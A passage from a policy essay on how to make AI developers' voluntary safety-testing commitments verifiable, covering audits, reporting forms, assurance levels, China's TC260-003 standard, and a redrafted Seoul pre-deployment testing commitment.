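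To be useful, the audit has to do more than match documents to promises. The auditor should check the company's account against records that were not produced for the audit, such as computer logs and raw test results, and should identify promises too vague to check instead of counting them as kept. The auditor should also interpret "internal controls" to include who can overrule the safety team when a launch date is close. It is uncertain whether auditors will read their task this broadly, since the first audits are more than a year away.

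The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to define terms that the RAISE Act leaves undefined, without waiting for legislators. For example, it could require every framework to name the version a developer will test, the kinds of test and the minimum testing time. That would address Governor Hochul's complaint about a lack of specificity. New York does not require audits, but an auditor in Illinois could use the extra detail if developers wrote one framework for both states.

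The same choice is still open in California, where SB 53 makes companies follow frameworks they write themselves. In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages risk for years. They describe the law as a "trust but verify" approach in which companies design their own practices and disclose evidence, and public bodies check the claims. They also warn that rules made too early could lock in policies that don't work.

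A state can trust a company to choose its own tests, but nobody can verify a promise to do what is "suitable", so the company's framework needs a minimum of detail. A sensible standard might let the company choose the method but require it to state, before testing begins, what it will do and what result would change its plans. An outsider could then check whether the company did what it said.

### Reporting forms and levels of assurance

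A standard report form specifies what a company must disclose. The Audit Cards proposal from Staufer and colleagues has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Under each heading, the auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits.

Current reports are weakest on the fifth heading. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, 17 contained nothing on how the evaluators were selected or paid. The average scores of Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2, so practice varied even within one company.

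These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. Birch could earn full marks by reporting that one engineer had quizzed a half-trained copy of the model for a day and explaining why. The report would still be useful because it would show readers how little Birch had done. A form can turn an unverifiable case into a latitude case, which critics can at least argue about. It also costs far less than another month of testing.

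A definition can also specify how sure an auditor must be. Accountants already distinguish two levels. For *limited assurance*, they mainly ask questions and analyse figures, and report that nothing they found suggests the company's statement is wrong. For *reasonable assurance*, they gather enough evidence to say that the statement is right in all important respects.

AI auditors could use the same distinction. At the lower level, an auditor might read a developer's test records and interview its staff, and at the higher level might also rerun some of the tests. Without stated levels, auditors could call either one an audit. If ten of a developer's 200 reported test results are wrong, an auditor who reruns 20 tests at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one error, and one who reruns 60 has about a 97% chance. A law could require the higher level only for tests that a release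 depends on.

### An interpreter for the industry

Nobody settles what the words in the voluntary commitments mean. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

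Besides testing, such a body could have decided in February 2026 whether OpenAI's misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, and published its reasoning so that other companies could follow it. It could also update a list of tests every few months, which legislators can't do.

The difficulty would be keeping this body independent. In England, the body that set out the desktop route for cladding represented the inspectors. If AI developers fund the interpreting body and sit on its board, its interpretations may favor them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees American brokers, and an AI body would probably need a similar overseer with the power to reject its rules.

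Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She wants measurement standards, mandatory repair of the faults that testers find, and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, she said, the evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise". The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would at least require leading developers to embed outside evaluators.

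### A precise standard in China

China has tried more precise wording. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003, on generative AI services for the public. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draws at least 1,000 at random, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90% of those drawn. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. China turned the document into a national standard in 2025.

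This test is defined clearly enough that nobody could mistake a memo for it. The rule on needless refusals is also clever, because without it a provider could pass with a model that refuses everything. But the numbers still depend on someone's judgment about which answers are acceptable. The questions also mostly concern the content of answers, such as political material and discrimination, so a model could pass even if it were able to break into a bank's computer systems.

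A pass mark also gives providers a reason to repeat the test. A model that gives acceptable answers to 89% of the questions in a very large bank falls just short of the 90% standard, but it will still pass on about one in six random draws of 1,000 questions. If the provider may draw five times and report the best result, the model's chance of passing rises to about 60%. A drafter can prevent this by requiring the provider to report every attempt.

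Training to the test is harder to prevent. Suppose a model handles 80% of new questions acceptably, and its developer has trained it on good answers to 60% of the bank. It will get those right and 80% of the rest, for a score of 92% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8). It passes but is no safer with questions it hasn't seen. Keeping the questions secret helps, but then the developer can't write them, and outsiders can't easily judge whether they are any good.

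### When to turn principles into rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) weighs these trade-offs for AI regulation in general. Specific rules give developers more certainty than broad principles and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they adapt less well, soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles and adding rules over time, while regulators and third parties closely monitor compliance and governments urgently build expertise.

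That advice depends on seven assumptions, including that many safety practices are still new, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that more rules might be preferable if any of these assumptions is wrong.

The assumption about regulators seems reasonable, but regulators can judge only what they can see. The Seoul text sets out principles without providing for close oversight. A government that adopts the recommended principles but postpones the oversight will get the weaknesses of principles without the benefit. The EU gained the powers to provide this oversight only four months ago.

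Schuett and colleagues also allow the right level of detail to differ between requirements. This is probably the most useful point for a drafter, because some parts of an evaluation duty go out of date much faster than others. A list of hacking tests may be useless within a year, while a rule that the company must test the version it releases, name the testers and publish the dates should last much longer.

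Durable rules can still burden developers. Twenty business days of outside testing for each of four releases a year adds up to 80 business days, which will be harder on a small developer than on Google. The 20-day period could also become too short. If one test has a model work on a task for five business days, testers can fit in only four consecutive runs and may need to run many copies at once. Drafters can reduce both problems by exempting minor updates and reviewing the length of the period every year.

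### Commitment I, redrafted

Under the original, companies should "assess the risks" of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", during training. A version that fills in every element, with illustrative numbers, might read as follows.

1. This commitment covers every general-purpose model that the company trains with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also covers any other model that matches one of these on the tests in the annex.
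2. The company will complete the tests below before anyone outside it can use the model, and before more than 50 employees use it for work other than developing or testing it. It will also run the annex's short tests once a month during training.
3. The company will test the version that people will use and a copy without safeguards. After any change, it will repeat each test whose result the change could plausibly affect.
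4. A test means giving the model tasks and recording what it does. For each risk in the annex, testers will use fixed tasks and will also try to cause harm by any method open to a capable attacker. Published research and results from other models may inform a test but can't replace it.
5. The company's staff and an outside team will each carry out tests. The outside team will own no part of the company, receive less than a fifth of its income from it, choose its own tests and have both versions for at least 20 business days.
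6. Before testing, the company will record the result for each risk at which it will add a named safeguard or withhold the model. If the tests can't show that the model is below that level, the company will treat it as above.
7. By the day of release, the company will publish the testers' names, the versions, dates, hours, access, methods, every result and its decision. It may remove details that would help an attacker, if it marks each removal. The outside team may publish its own report within 30 business days.
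8. An independent body will revise the annex every six months, rule on disputes about these words and publish its reasons.

| Element | What the redraft settles | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Staff and an outside team, with limits on ownership and income | Whether the team is skilled enough |
| Activity | Fixed tasks and attacks on the model itself | What a "capable attacker" could do |
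| Which model | A computing threshold and a comparison by tests; the versions to check | Which changes could "plausibly" affect a result |
| When | Before outside use or wide internal use, and monthly in training | Whether an employee is testing the model or using it |
| Standard | Minimum time, and who bears the burden of proof | Whether the tests are good enough to show low risk |
| What follows | A safeguard or no release; a public report by a fixed day | Where the company sets the level, and what would help an attacker |

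These definitions would change the outcome of several earlier disputes. Google's publication of its Gemini 2.5 Pro report 22 days after release would be a clear breach, whether or not Google called the model experimental. If the annex listed autonomy as a risk, OpenAI could not rely on a lack of evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Meta's hacking tests would not count as testing for self-replication if the annex listed that too. Birch would fail almost every clause.

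The redraft would still be voluntary. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a law and still carry no penalty for ignoring it. Some of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul would probably have refused this text, perhaps over the 20 days or the monthly tests. Governments would then have had to choose between fewer signatories and a weaker clause.

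Clause 6 leaves the most important decision with the company, which could set its danger level so high that no model would reach it. The independent body could set the levels instead, but it would need better evidence than anyone now has about how much ability is dangerous. Clause 4 has a similar weakness, because a mediocre team could use its full 20 days without settling whether a capable attacker would have done more.
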